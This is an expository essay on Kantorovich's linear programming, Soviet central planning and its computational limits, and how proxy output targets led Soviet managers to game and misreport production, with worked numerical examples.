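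To make one more X, machine 1 gives up one Y and machine 2 gives up two. X should therefore go to machine 1 first. If machine 1 spends the whole hour on X and machine 2 spends it on Y, they make 6 X and 4 Y. That is still only 4 sets, but now Y is the part in short supply, so machine 1 should switch to Y for some of the hour. If it spends a fraction *h* of the hour on X, the two outputs match when

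6*h* = 6(1 − *h*) + 4

This gives *h* = 5/6. The workshop then makes 5 X and 5 Y, or 5 sets.

Kantorovich's method reaches the same plan by putting a provisional value on each part. Suppose the planner guesses that an X is worth 1.5 Y. Measured in Y, an hour on machine 1 is worth 6 × 1.5 = 9 if it makes X and 6 if it makes Y, so it makes X. An hour on machine 2 is worth 3 if it makes X and 4 if it makes Y, so it makes Y. Y then comes out short, so the planner raises its value until an hour on one of the machines is worth the same whichever part it makes. This happens on machine 1 when X and Y have equal value. The planner finishes by dividing machine 1's time so that the outputs of X and Y match. With more products the calculation takes more rounds, and in each round the planner finds the product in shortest supply, raises its value and reassigns the machines.

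We can also use the values to prove that the plan is the best one. Let a complete set be worth 1, so that each X and each Y is worth 0.5. An hour on machine 1 yields parts worth at most 3, and an hour on machine 2 yields parts worth at most 2. No plan can therefore produce parts worth more than 5 or complete more than 5 sets, so a plan that completes 5 cannot be improved. Mathematicians call the search for such values the dual of the original problem.

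The values are also shadow prices in the usual sense. Given one extra X, the workshop could rearrange its work and complete half a set more. A little more time on machine 1 would add sets at a rate of 3 an hour, and a little more on machine 2 would add them at 2 an hour.

Gardner gives the multipliers for the real plywood problem as 0.3678, 0.2287, 0.1839, 0.1226 and 0.0970 for woods 1 to 5. Wood 1 is slow to peel, so a unit of it counts for nearly four times as much as a unit of wood 5. If each machine peels whichever wood adds the most value by these multipliers, the day's output is worth about 13.65. A unit of the required mixture is worth about 0.1734, so the most the machines can make is 78.7 units. Iudin's plan produces exactly that, so no other plan can beat it. Kantorovich estimated that a solution could take 5 or 6 hours by hand, but that an engineer could check it in 10 to 15 minutes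 and leave the long calculation to an assistant.

The multipliers also show how much an error in the data would matter. A day of machine 5 is worth 1.563 on wood 3 and 1.557 on wood 4. With an error of half a per cent in the machine's measured rates, the calculation might have assigned it to the wrong wood, but hardly any output would have been lost. This supports Kantorovich's reply to critics who said the data were often doubtful. He compared the method to picking out eggs by size. The larger of two eggs may be rotten, but someone who takes the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 is very unlikely to have chosen badly overall. The argument assumes that the errors are not all in the same direction.

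### The values depend on the assortment

Now suppose that a set needs two X and one Y. The machines are the same as before. With machine 1 on X and machine 2 on Y, the workshop still makes 6 X and 4 Y, but this time X is short, since 6 X are enough for only 3 sets. Machine 2 has to help. If it spends a fraction *k* of its hour on X, there are two X for every Y when

6 + 2*k* = 2 × 4(1 − *k*)

This gives *k* = 1/5, and the workshop makes 6.4 X and 3.2 Y, or 3.2 sets. Machine 2 is now the one that divides its time between X and Y. It can make two Y in the time it takes to make one X, so an X is worth twice as much as a Y.

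| | One X per Y | Two X per Y |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 5/6 of the hour on X, 1/6 on Y | all on X |
| Machine 2 | all on Y | 1/5 of the hour on X, 4/5 on Y |
| Complete sets an hour | 5 | 3.2 |
| Value of one X, in sets | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value of one Y, in sets | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of an hour on machine 1, in sets | 3 | 2.4 |
| Value of an hour on machine 2, in sets | 2 | 0.8 |

The check works as before: the two machine hours are worth 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 sets, so no plan can complete more.

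Changing the assortment from one X per Y to two also raises the value of an hour on machine 1 from 1.5 to 3 times that of an hour on machine 2. Suppose the manager can afford a little extra machine time, and an hour on machine 1 costs twice as much as an hour on machine 2. He should buy time on machine 2 if he needs one X per Y, but on machine 1 if he needs two.

Kantorovich later renamed the multipliers "objectively determined valuations", mainly for political reasons, according to Gardner. "Objectively determined" was meant to keep critics from linking them with Western theories of subjective value, and "valuations" distinguished them from value in Marx's sense. Ellman (2022), in *Leonid Kantorovich*, notes that in 1939 a charge of "anti-Marxist bourgeois views" could be fatal. The new name is fair insofar as two people who start with the same machines and the same assortment can calculate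 the same values. Kantorovich wrote that the ratio between the multipliers depended on all the conditions of the problem, and he showed how it would change if a workshop had more lathes. The assortment is also one of those conditions but, unlike the number of lathes, it is a decision rather than a fact.

Even with everything fixed, the values may not be unique. If a set needs three X and two Y, the workshop's 6 X and 4 Y make complete sets with nothing left over. Neither machine then splits its time between products, and any value of X between one and two units of Y is consistent with the plan. Gardner notes the same possibility in his own example.

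Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* argues that taking the assortment as given has "all the advantages of theft over honest toil" and only postpones the choice of values. The workshop illustrates this. A planner who asks for two X per Y never writes down a value, but on these machines his choice makes an X worth two Y. For an enterprise with no assigned product mix, Kantorovich's paper instead proposes maximising the rouble value of output, which requires someone to supply the prices.

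The charge is strongest where the proportions are a matter of choice. Cockshott, in *Mises, Kantorovich and Socialist Economic Calculation*, illustrates the method with car bodies and engines, and then with four wheels for every engine. The car's design fixes these proportions, and a body without an engine is nearly useless, so it is reasonable to count only complete sets. But people could use towels and sheets in many proportions, and a household that can't get another towel may still be glad of another sheet. The formula assigns no value to that extra sheet.

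Someone other than the engineers chose the plywood mixture. Kantorovich wrote that an enterprise had to keep to the state's proportions whether it fell short of its plan or exceeded it. Gardner calls the problem "value free" as stated, but presumes that "some value idea" lay behind the mixture.

Cockshott regards the method as an indirect answer to Mises's argument about the lack of a common unit, since Kantorovich ranked plans on a single scale without prices. But the unit is one complete set of a given assortment of products, and the method cannot determine whether that assortment is worth producing.

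### Why the method suited the factory

The trust's engineers had the data and a goal they had no need to dispute. Kantorovich reported the objection that a planner might not know the output rates. He replied that any normally run enterprise needed them anyway, to set work norms and calculate wages. He limited this claim to factories that make the same things repeatedly, because nobody has rates for an item made once, and he urged caution in farming, where expected yields are rough guesses. One weakness in his reply is that people have a reason to misstate rates that affect their pay. But a peeling machine's output is easier to check than most things a planner needs to know, since an inspector can watch the machine for a day.

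The problem was also small enough to solve with pencil and paper, with 40 rates and five multipliers. Because the best plan needed only 12 pairings of machine and wood for eight machines, at most four machines had to change woods during the day. The plan was therefore practical even though nobody had written down a limit on changeovers. Where a plan did ignore some practical detail, Kantorovich expected people to adjust it afterwards, using the multipliers to find the changes that reduced output least.

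Under these conditions, calculation could beat experience. Kantorovich wrote that people had so far settled such questions "by eye or by feel". He gave an example in which a builder needs 100 sets of boards, each with one board of 2.9 metres, one of 2.1 and one of 1.5, and has to saw them from 7.4-metre lengths. The obvious way is to cut one set from each length, which takes 100 lengths and leaves 90 metres of scrap. The best plan combines three cutting patterns:

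- 30 lengths cut into one 2.9 and three 1.5s;
- 10 lengths cut into two 2.9s and one 1.5;
- 50 lengths cut into one 2.9 and two 2.1s.

This takes 90 lengths and leaves 16 metres of scrap. Kantorovich thought that an engineer should spend a couple of hours on such problems and not "leave this matter entirely to the workers". A skilled sawyer might well have found a better pattern than one set per length, but he could not have told whether it was the best. But the calculation includes none of the sawyer's knowledge of which boards would split or warp.

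In another example, three excavators have to complete three kinds of earthwork, which takes 322 hours under a poor assignment and 282 under the best one. Kantorovich pointed out that none of the usual indicators would reveal the loss, because even under the poor assignment every machine is fully occupied and meets its norm.

Kantorovich wrongly believed that most of these problems were peculiar to the Soviet economy, because capitalists chose their products for profit and cared little about making full use of their machines. According to a biography by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, Dantzig developed his own method independently, before Kantorovich's work reached the United States. Western firms also used linear programming, though Cockshott notes that they usually maximised sales revenue instead of the number of complete sets.

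Kantorovich had other successes with limited problems, even as Soviet officials resisted his proposals for national planning. A factory that built railway freight carriages used his cutting methods for many years. Ellman also credits him with finding the best method for calculating urban public transport fares. Fares are harder than plywood in one respect, because passengers may change their journeys when the price changes, whereas a peeling machine's output doesn't depend on the value a planner puts on the wood.

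## Linear programming for the whole Soviet economy

In 1942 Kantorovich finished the first version of a book on planning the whole Soviet economy with linear programming. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, rejected the idea, and the book did not appear until 1959. In the meantime Gosplan's officials kept planning by hand with a much simpler method, the material balance.

### Planning by material balances

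To draw up a material balance, officials listed the expected supplies of a product on one side of a table and its planned uses on the other. If the uses exceeded the supplies, they raised a factory's target or cut a user's allocation. They usually started from the previous year's figures and added a few per cent, a practice known as planning from the achieved level. This saved work, but it meant that any coal a plant wasted one year was included in its allocation for the next.

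A change in one balance upsets others. Suppose that each tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses 0.2 tonnes of steel. The planners want another 100 tonnes of steel for builders. This takes 100 tonnes of coal, which takes 20 tonnes of steel, which takes 20 tonnes of coal, which takes 4 tonnes of steel, and so on. The rounds add up to 125 tonnes of each. If the planners stop after the first round and order 100 tonnes of each, the mines will use 20 tonnes of the new steel and the builders will get only 80.

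In a chapter of Kovács's *Communist Planning versus Rationality* (2022), the historian Andrei Belykh describes how Aleksandr Bogdanov proposed in 1921 to calculate a plan by starting from what the population needed and working back through the supplies. But there were too many products to do this by hand. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) draws on Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973) to explain the shortcuts that officials took. They typically adjusted the targets of a factory's suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers. They often balanced only the 10,000 or so most important products, so a factory could stand idle for months for lack of something that nobody had planned. They also grouped different products together. Steel tubes came in thousands of types, but the planners balanced a few broad classes by weight, so the total tonnage could match while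 some types piled up and others ran short.

P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* notes that officials had to keep amending the plan during the year to correct the resulting errors. Even a consistent set of balances would not have shown whether a different plan was better.

### What the optimal planners proposed

In his 1959 book *The Best Use of Economic Resources*, Kantorovich proposed that planners calculate the plan and its shadow prices together. Enterprises would then pay for scarce resources at prices based on these values. He also insisted on detail. According to *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, he criticised the economist Wassily Leontief's input–output tables, which show how much each industry uses of the others' products, for lumping together huge parts of the economy.

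Viktor Novozhilov, a Leningrad economist whom Kantorovich had influenced, took the list of final products as given and minimised the labour needed to make them. Suppose an excavator would save 300 hours of labour at one building site and 500 at another. If the first site gets it, the second has to spend 500 more hours. Novozhilov counted such hours against using the excavator at the first site. Since they exceed the 300 hours saved there, the excavator should go to the second site.

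Novozhilov measured costs in hours of labour, which made his method look Marxist. Katsenelinboigen, who had helped to develop optimal planning for its first fifteen years, thought this appearance did not justify the problems it caused. In *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986), he objected that Novozhilov had to convert skilled and unskilled work into a single kind of labour. Mises had made the same objection to planning in labour hours. The model also did not help planners decide how much of each final product to make.

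The new school soon had official support. Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician and member of the Academy of Sciences, opened a laboratory for mathematical economics in the late 1950s. In 1963 the Academy founded the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute under Nikolai Fedorenko. A 1954 letter to the premier had already promised that Kantorovich's methods would raise final output by at least 50 to 70 per cent, and ten years later some experts, including Fedorenko, expected mathematics and computers to double the rate of growth. These figures were speculative, because nobody had ever run an economy this way.

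Fedorenko's institute called its programme the "system for the optimal functioning of the economy", or SOFE. It treated the economy as a hierarchy with one objective function at the top. Its economists accepted that one office could not plan everything, so they wanted to guide enterprises with shadow prices and let each of them pursue its own profit. Dantzig and his colleague Philip Wolfe had devised a procedure that shows how this might work. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, describe its steps:

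1. The centre announces trial prices for the resources that enterprises share.
2. Each enterprise works out its most profitable programme at those prices and reports it.
3. The centre revises the prices in light of the reports, and the process repeats.

If the constraints are linear, and no enterprise's production directly affects what another can produce, the process can reach the best plan. It resembles Lange's scheme, but enterprises report their intentions, so nobody has to wait for real shortages. Kantorovich likewise distinguished competition among plans from competition on a market.

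However, the centre has to set some quantities as well as prices. In the workshop with two machines, an hour on machine 1 is worth the same at the shadow prices whether it makes X or Y, so its operator has no reason to spend exactly the required five-sixths of an hour on X. A slightly higher price for X would make him spend the whole hour on it.

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, relied more on computers than on prices. His proposed network, OGAS, would have linked Gosplan, the ministries and the enterprises. Anatolii Kitov, another computer specialist, had suggested a national system of computing centres in 1958. In *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, Kantorovich's allies see Glushkov as a rival who wants an all-knowing computer to run the economy without money. They are delighted by a paper which calculates that his plan, with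 50 million variables, would take a hundred million years to compute. That figure comes from the novel, and the real projects overlapped. *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson 2018) describes SOFE's models as the intended software for OGAS, which the Communist Party's congress ordered to be developed in 1971.

### Local successes

From 1966 to 1978, Soviet organisations installed almost 4,000 automated management systems. Ericson's breakdown includes over 1,300 for technological processes, 1,200 in enterprises and almost 900 in territorial organisations. But these systems did not necessarily optimise anything, and Gosplan used its computers mainly to process information. For its 1976–90 long-range plan, Gosplan built an input–output model with 18 sectors and expanded it to 260 products for the end of each five-year period, but it never put the results into an actual plan.

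Optimisation did better within single industries. In steel, about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 types of product from 500 producers, and each producer was better at some types than at others. The optimal planners used linear programming to assign the orders to producers. This is the plywood problem on a larger scale, with producers in place of peeling machines and steel products in place of woods. A fuller version includes the cost of shipping steel to each customer. The planners did not have to decide what the economy needed, because the customers' orders set the mix of products.

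Other projects included a plan for locating cement production in Central Asia. Weitzman (1975), in *Review of Planning Problems in the USSR*, particularly praised Ellman's detailed case studies of working models, so there is good evidence that some organisations used these methods. There is much less evidence of large savings. Said calls the gains in efficiency modest, and Katsenelinboigen concluded in the 1980s that mathematical economics had not significantly affected the Soviet economy, whose growth had continued to slow.

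A real saving in one factory could cause trouble elsewhere. The factory that used Kantorovich's cutting methods to build railway carriages saved a considerable amount of metal, so it produced less of the scrap that steel mills needed. In *Leonid Kantorovich*, Ellman recounts that the mills complained and that Party officials in Leningrad accused Kantorovich of complicity in economic sabotage. His military work protected him. The mills' complaint was understandable, since their plans presumably assumed the old supply of scrap. The factory's cutting plan covered only the factory, whereas a model of the whole economy would have included the loss of scrap along with the saving in metal.

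### Why optimal planning stayed partial

Ideology delayed the work. In a 1943 discussion, a statistics professor asked who else talked about an optimum and answered "the fascist Pareto", meaning the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Orthodox Marxists also objected that shadow prices gave value to land and machines as well as labour. But Kantorovich, Novozhilov and Nemchinov received the Lenin Prize in 1965, so ideology cannot be the main reason their methods had so little influence afterwards. Katsenelinboigen thought that political leaders could find a passage in Marx or Lenin to justify almost anything. He thought mathematical planning appealed to many of them because it promised efficiency without requiring them to share power, while its more liberal critics called it an attempt to build a golden cage.

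Officials had practical reasons to resist. According to Said, the optimal solution for the cement industry required closing some plants that were inefficient or too far from their customers, but they stayed open for political reasons. Gosplan dismissed SOFE's plans as forecasts that lacked the force of orders. When reformers tried using prices and profits to guide enterprises, administrators feared losing control. They had reasons beyond self-interest, since Ericson reports that experiments which worked under protected conditions also had unintended effects on the planned economy around them. In the early 1970s Gosplan downgraded its department for mathematical methods and merged it into another. Kantorovich wondered in his last interview whether his models needed "the communist person", which Ellman takes to mean someone who puts society's interests above his own.

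The data were poor too. One researcher whom Said quotes complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent on modelling. A model of production needs norms, which are figures for how much of each input a unit of output requires. Soviet planners had more than 400 million of them. Many were averages for broad groups of products, and officials set some too optimistically to put pressure on factories. The true requirements also kept changing with local conditions. Because many ministries made the same goods, Gosplan's balances covered only about 60 per cent of many critical products. Managers also had reasons to misreport what their factories could do.

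Errors in norms are worse for a national plan than for the plywood trust. The trust's engineers could measure a peeling machine's rate in a day, and a small error in it did little harm. In the steel and coal example, suppose the mines use 0.3 tonnes of steel per tonne of coal but the norm is still 0.2. The planners order 125 tonnes of each, the mines take 37.5 tonnes of steel, and the builders get 87.5 instead of 100. Any other plan that depends on those builders is then wrong as well.

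### Whose preferences?

A national plan also needed an objective function. Modellers had avoided this problem in the industry models by using official prices and existing orders, but officials had not set those prices to reflect scarcity. If the price of coal is too low, minimising cost at official prices leads to methods that waste coal. In Said's view, the optimal planners often had to optimise objective functions that made no sense.

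Soviet economists had been looking for a better objective since the 1920s. Stanislav Strumilin suggested in 1921 that planners maximise social utility with the labour available. Five years later, Vladimir Bazarov wanted them to reach a chosen future economy by the shortest path, but it was too difficult to specify what the economy should look like in ten or fifteen years. Ericson distinguishes three approaches within SOFE:

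- maximise production, or minimise its cost, given targets that politicians have set;
- maximise an objective built on "rational, scientifically based norms", Nemchinov's approach;
- maximise an objective based on user demand, with feedback like that of a market, the approach of the economist Viktor Volkonskii.

Political targets may settle how much steel goes to tanks or housing, but no politician can rank millions of products. Scientific norms are more useful for planning diets than for choosing coat colours. Demand reflects users' wishes only for goods they have had a chance to buy, and it also depends on their incomes and the prices that planners set. Katsenelinboigen describes the overall goal as the greatest possible satisfaction of the people, but this does not give planners the weights that a formula needs.

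Shalizi doubts that even a dictator could have a complete ranking of preferences to impose on everyone else, though the phrase "planners' preferences", which he takes from the economist Alec Nove, may suggest one. A dictator has to leave the details to officials, who settle them through negotiation, favouritism and arbitrary rules. The Hungarian economist János Kornai met the same difficulty when he built planning models for politicians to use.

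Planners can identify some improvements without ranking every possible outcome. Ellman, an exchange student in the Soviet Union from 1965 to 1967, found the search for an optimum bizarre. He thought it obvious that the country should first get good food into shops that were open to everyone and had no queues. Few people would have disagreed, though planners would still have had to decide which other uses of labour and transport to give up for it.

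### A thousand years for one plan

Could planners with an agreed objective and good data have computed the best plan? Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years rests on the best guarantee he knew of for a linear programme with *n* variables and *m* constraints, which is that the number of steps is at most proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *ε* is the error that the planners will tolerate. If the number of constraints grows in step with the number of variables, the work grows as *n* to the power 3.5.

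Nove counted 12 million Soviet products, distinguishing types of ball-bearing and sizes of brown shoes. In 2012, a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes, though Shalizi generously assumed one second. Specifying each product at a thousand locations raises the number of variables to 12 billion. By a formula in which solving time grows with the number of variables to the power 3.5, this multiplies the time by about 32 billion, from one second to about a thousand years. Goods are also needed at particular times, and planning separately for each of the 52 weeks of a year would multiply the time by about another million.

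A less exact answer would save little time, because the error enters the formula only through its logarithm. Accepting an error of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent would only halve the work. As far as anyone knew, computing only the prices and leaving the quantities to enterprises would not help either, because finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.

The estimate of a thousand years is weaker than it looks, because the formula gives an upper limit that covers even the hardest problems. If we read it as a literal count of steps, a problem with 12 million variables could take 6 × 10²⁴ steps, or almost 200,000 years on a computer that performs a trillion steps a second. Yet programs in 2012 solved problems of this size in minutes. Practical problems are evidently much easier than the worst case, and the time they take may also grow more slowly as variables are added. The estimate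 depends heavily on that growth rate, even if we keep Shalizi's starting point of one second for 12 million variables.

| Time grows in proportion to | Time for 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
| *n* | 17 minutes |
| *n*² | 12 days |
| *n*³ | 32 years |
| *n*^3.5 | 1,000 years |

### Sparsity and larger computers

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have argued that central planning is computationally feasible. An economy's equations are sparse because most products directly use only a few of the millions of possible inputs, and a computer can skip the rest. Cockshott's 1990 paper, which Shalizi discusses, starts from a list of the final goods wanted and works out the resources they require. Its method is related to the steel and coal calculation, in which each round was a fifth the size of the one before. If 12 billion products have 100 inputs each, a round takes 1.2 trillion multiplications.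 A computer that does a billion a second needs 20 minutes per round, so a few dozen rounds would take less than a day.

Shalizi objects that this only adds up the resources for a plan that someone has already chosen. The method assumes that planners know how much of each product they want and have settled on one way to make it. If steelmakers can use either coal or electricity, the rounds show what each choice would require but not which is better. That depends on how scarce coal and electricity are, which depends on the rest of the plan. Kantorovich invented his method because the plywood trust faced this kind of choice. Some of Cockshott's later papers state the full optimisation problem, but Shalizi says they do not address how much harder it is to solve.

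Shalizi is right that adding up inputs is not the same as optimising, so Cockshott's method could not have found the best plan. It would still have improved on material balances. Gosplan's officials could not add up all the inputs by hand, and stopping after the first suppliers caused shortages. A computer that added up all the inputs would have prevented many of them.

Sparsity helps with optimisation most when planners can also divide the problem into nearly separate parts. If the thousand locations were independent, a computcould plan them one at a time in a thousand seconds, but they exchange goods and compete for the same labour. Planners could ignore some of these links, but each part would then behave much like a firm that ignores the others. Shalizi thinks that prices and other signals could limit the damage, but would make the system more like a market. A market would not find the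 planner's optimum either. He cites work by Rob Axtell in which pairs of traders approach a set of equilibrium prices in a time that grows only as *n*², but the outcome depends on who trades with whom.

Shalizi expected computer speed to double about every year and a half, which gives nine or ten doublings between 2012 and 2026. Cutting the time from a few minutes to the one second he assumed would take six to eight of those. The remaining one to four would reduce the thousand-year estimate for one plan to between about 60 and 500 years, if work still grows as *n*^3.5.

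However, Shalizi's 12 billion variables are no longer too many in themselves. Engineers at LinkedIn, the professional networking company, reported in 2020 that they had solved linear programmes with about a trillion variables. Their programmes matched users with items, and most of the constraints applied to one user at a time, so many computers could share the work. A national plan has long supply chains and many shared resources, so LinkedIn's result doesn't show that a computer could solve one.

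### When half a factory is no use

These estimates all assume linear production. Falling returns, where each extra tonne takes more inputs than the last, are not much harder to handle. Rising returns are much harder, because planners can no longer expect a mix of two good plans to be good. Half of one plan and half of another may mean two half-used factories, each with the full cost of staying open. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex. With 50 possible factories that can each be open or closed, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Good methods can quickly rule out most of them in many practical cases, though not all.

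Non-convexity also makes shadow prices less useful. Suppose a town needs 100 tonnes of cement a day. A local plant, which could make 120, costs 1,000 roubles a day to keep open plus 10 roubles for each tonne. Cement from elsewhere costs 25 roubles a tonne. The local plant can supply the town for 2,000 roubles a day instead of 2,500, so it should stay open. But because it has spare capacity, one more tonne costs only 10 roubles, which is the shadow price. At that price the plant's daily revenue is 1,000 roubles, so it loses 1,000 roubles a day. If planners closed plants that made a loss at shadow prices, they would close this one and waste 500 roubles a day.

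Ellman and Weitzman disagreed about how serious such limits are. Kantorovich thought that planners could use shadow prices to judge small changes without recalculating the whole plan, and Ellman replied that this is not valid in general. Weitzman considered the criticism much too strong. If production is convex, a new project that loses money at the shadow prices of the best plan cannot improve that plan. A profitable project will improve it if it is small enough not to change the prices. Weitzman was right about small projects under these conditions, but deciding whether to keep a cement plant open often does not meet them.

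The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch knew that economies of scale were common in enterprises. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he suggested that planners could offer managers a bonus that peaks at the desired output. He thought this possible for a few very important decisions but "absolutely impossible" for all the details of an economy. Private firms also have fixed costs, and Shalizi points out that these lead to monopolies and undermine the usual proofs that markets are efficient. So non-convexity is a problem for planners, but not by itself a reason to prefer a market.

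### What a faster computer would have supplied

With a 2026 computer in 1970, Gosplan's officials could have traced every order back through all its suppliers, balanced the supply and use of thin and thick steel tubes separately, and compared thousands of plans for the cement industry. They could also have told a minister how much it cost to keep a badly placed plant open. These would have been large gains over hand calculation, whether or not the officials found a true optimum for the whole country.

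Even with a faster computer, the minister might have kept the plant open, because he would have had no more reason to close it. The computer would not have corrected a norm that a factory had changed the week before, or settled whether to produce more housing or more tanks. It might have made some of the missing data easier to collect, but someone would still have had to report them honestly.

Katsenelinboigen thought the theory could be useful even without a complete numerical model, because it could help planners make rough decisions in a reasonable direction instead of "exact decisions in a false direction". Weitzman likewise expected the largest savings to come from managers and engineers who understood what they gave up by using a resource one way rather than another. This understanding takes very little computing, but a Soviet manager who had it still had to meet the targets his superiors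 set.

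## Soviet output targets and other stand-ins for what is wanted

Soviet ministries judged enterprises by success indicators, the figures used to decide whether a manager had fulfilled the plan and earned a bonus. No ministry could list every size and grade its customers needed, so it usually set a proxy objective, a target for total output, and left the details to the manager. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who had interviewed emigrants from Soviet industry, described the resulting problems from the managers' side in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Alec Nove analysed them in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958).

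### Tonnes, metres, roubles and tonne-kilometres

Suppose a steel mill can roll either thick or thin sheet, at these invented rates:

| An hour spent on | Tonnes | Square metres |
|---|---|---|
| sheet 4 mm thick | 10 | 318 |
| sheet 1 mm thick | 4 | 510 |

The manager does best by rolling only thick sheet if the ministry counts tonnes, and only thin sheet if it counts square metres. Neither total depends on which sheet the customers need.

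There are many reports of real cases like this. According to Said, thin steel tubes were always in short supply because factories could meet their tonnage targets more easily with thick ones. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured output by weight. Time magazine reported in *Pitfalls In the Planning* that pipe factories had a reason not to switch from cast iron to plastic, since lighter pipe would have put them behind on their quotas. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where users check popular claims, found a case in Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* of a chemical equipment factory that avoided better models because they weighed less.

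Counting in roubles let planners add up unlike goods, but gross output included the cost of bought-in materials. A coat with 20 roubles' worth of cloth and 10 roubles' worth of work counted as 30 roubles of output. The same work on cloth worth 60 roubles counted as 70, so a manager could raise his output by choosing more expensive cloth. Transport enterprises had targets in tonne-kilometres, the weight carried times the distance. Ten tonnes of bricks from a kiln 50 kilometres away counted as 500 tonne-kilometres, while the same bricks from a kiln 200 kilometres away counted as 2,000.

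In the most famous story, a nail factory makes one enormous nail to meet its tonnage target. The story comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which the Skeptics contributors trace to 1954. In their translation, a worker asks who needs such a nail, and his boss replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported that a nail factory at Kuibyshev had made only small nails when its quota was set by number, then only large ones when the quota was set by weight. The contributors found no independent confirmation of this report. The cartoonist may have exaggerated a real case, or the reporter may have heard a joke. Khrushchev's account of the chandeliers is better evidence, since he had no reason to make Soviet industry look foolish.

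### Optimal cutting at the Egorov works

In another well-known story, Kantorovich's methods got the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad into trouble because they were effective. *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)* (Uchoa and Sadykov, 2024) describes how the mathematician Viktor Zalgaller planned metal cutting there in 1948 and 1949 under Kantorovich's supervision. One example in the book the two men later wrote had 71 different rectangular parts. They had no computers, according to a note from St. Petersburg University. In his preface, Kantorovich credits the plant's technologists, foremen and workers with an active part in the work.

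A smaller example from the book shows how much better cutting can reduce scrap. Each finished article needs two pieces of length 1,400, four of length 950 and one of length 650, and the plant cuts them from bars of length 5,000. If workers cut only one kind of piece from each bar, they use about 1.61 bars per article. The best plan uses three patterns equally often:

- three pieces of 1,400 and one of 650;
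- five pieces of 950;
- one piece of 1,400, three of 950 and one of 650.

This takes 1.5 bars per article. The plant uses 7 per cent less metal, but its scrap falls by 69 per cent, from 798 units of length per article to 250. The plant would therefore fall far short of a scrap target based on the old method.

According to a profile of Kantorovich on the news site NeMoskva (2026), the Egorov works improved its use of metal by 4 per cent in 1949, but missed its target for delivering scrap and nearly lost its bonus. The profile says its superiors then demanded another 4 per cent the next year, which would have meant using 101 per cent of the metal, and Kantorovich had to provide a paper from the Academy stating that this was impossible. The popular-science site Scientific Russia also reports the missed scrap target and the impossible demand. The arithmetic is plausible, because the best plan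 in the book's example puts 96.7 per cent of the metal into finished pieces, and a further gain of four percentage points would bring the figure to 100.7.

Neither site names a source. Better evidence comes from *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (Vershik, 2007), a memoir by a mathematician who had attended Kantorovich's lectures. Vershik confirms that Zalgaller tried to introduce optimal cutting at the plant. He also recalls that proposals for optimal cutting clashed with bonuses for collecting waste metal, but does not say this happened at Egorov. Kantorovich's preface mentions no such conflict, though criticism of planners was unlikely to appear in a Soviet handbook of 1951. The steel mills' complaint that Ellman recounts also suggests that the conflict over scrap was real. The 101 per cent figure may have been exaggerated in retelling.

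All the metal that enters a plant ends up in a part or in the scrap heap. A ministry that wants more of the metal to end up in parts cannot also demand as much scrap as before, unless the plant uses more metal.

### The ratchet effect and hidden capacity

The demand for a further 4 per cent is an example of the ratchet effect, in which planners base next year's target on this year's output, so a good year makes the next target harder to meet.

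Suppose a plant can make 110 tonnes a year and its target is 100. The manager earns a bonus of 1,000 roubles for reaching the target, plus 40 for each tonne above it, but nothing if he falls short. The planners set each new target 2 tonnes above the previous year's output. If he makes 110 tonnes, he earns 1,400 roubles, but the next target is 112, which the plant cannot reach, so he earns no bonus in later years if he keeps making 110. If he only just meets each target, output rises from 100 tonnes to 110 over six years, and he earns 1,000 roubles each year. The plant then makes 30 tonnes less over the six years than it could have.

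The manager earns more by holding back only if the planners cannot see the plant's capacity and he expects to stay. A manager leaving at the end of the year would make 110 tonnes and take the 1,400 roubles. The planners could also promise to keep the target at 100 tonnes for six years, and a manager who stayed would then make 110 every year. But they would have to keep that promise even when they could see that the target was too easy.

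Managers also had reasons to exaggerate what they needed. Suppose a plant needs 100 tonnes of steel and the planners usually cut requests by a fifth. A manager who asks for 100 tonnes gets 80, so he asks for 125. If the planners catch on and cut by more, he asks for more again. The Marxist writer Tony Cliff describes managers who inflated their requests and kept hidden reserves because they feared running out. They also made their own parts, down to the bolts and screws. He quotes Berliner's observation that they paid no interest on the stocks they held, so hoarding cost them little, though it made the general shortage worse.

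Such habits made even the planners' measure of success unreliable. A Soviet text on the economic reforms of the 1960s, *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, warns that an enterprise with a demanding plan may fail to exceed it. A plant that has hidden a fifth of its capacity can easily report 105 per cent of its target. Said writes that planners preferred the CIA's estimates for some Soviet commodities to reports from local Party bosses, even though the CIA thought its own data very poor.

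Soviet officials did try to reward honesty. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), Weitzman analysed a bonus scheme from the early 1970s in which managers helped to set their own targets. Suppose a manager earns 3 roubles for each tonne he promises and 2 for each tonne above his promise, and loses 5 for each tonne he falls short. If his plant can make 110 tonnes, he has these choices:

| Promise | Output | Bonus in roubles |
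|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 300 + 20 = 320 |
| 110 | 110 | 330 |
| 120 | 110 | 360 − 50 = 310 |

Within a single year, the plant manager does best by truthfully promising what the plant can produce. This holds for any capacity, as long as each promised tonne earns him more than a tonne above the promise would, and less than he loses for a tonne short of it. But if the planners use this year's promise to set harsher terms next year, he again has a reason to hide what the plant can do.

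### Omission, gaming and misreporting

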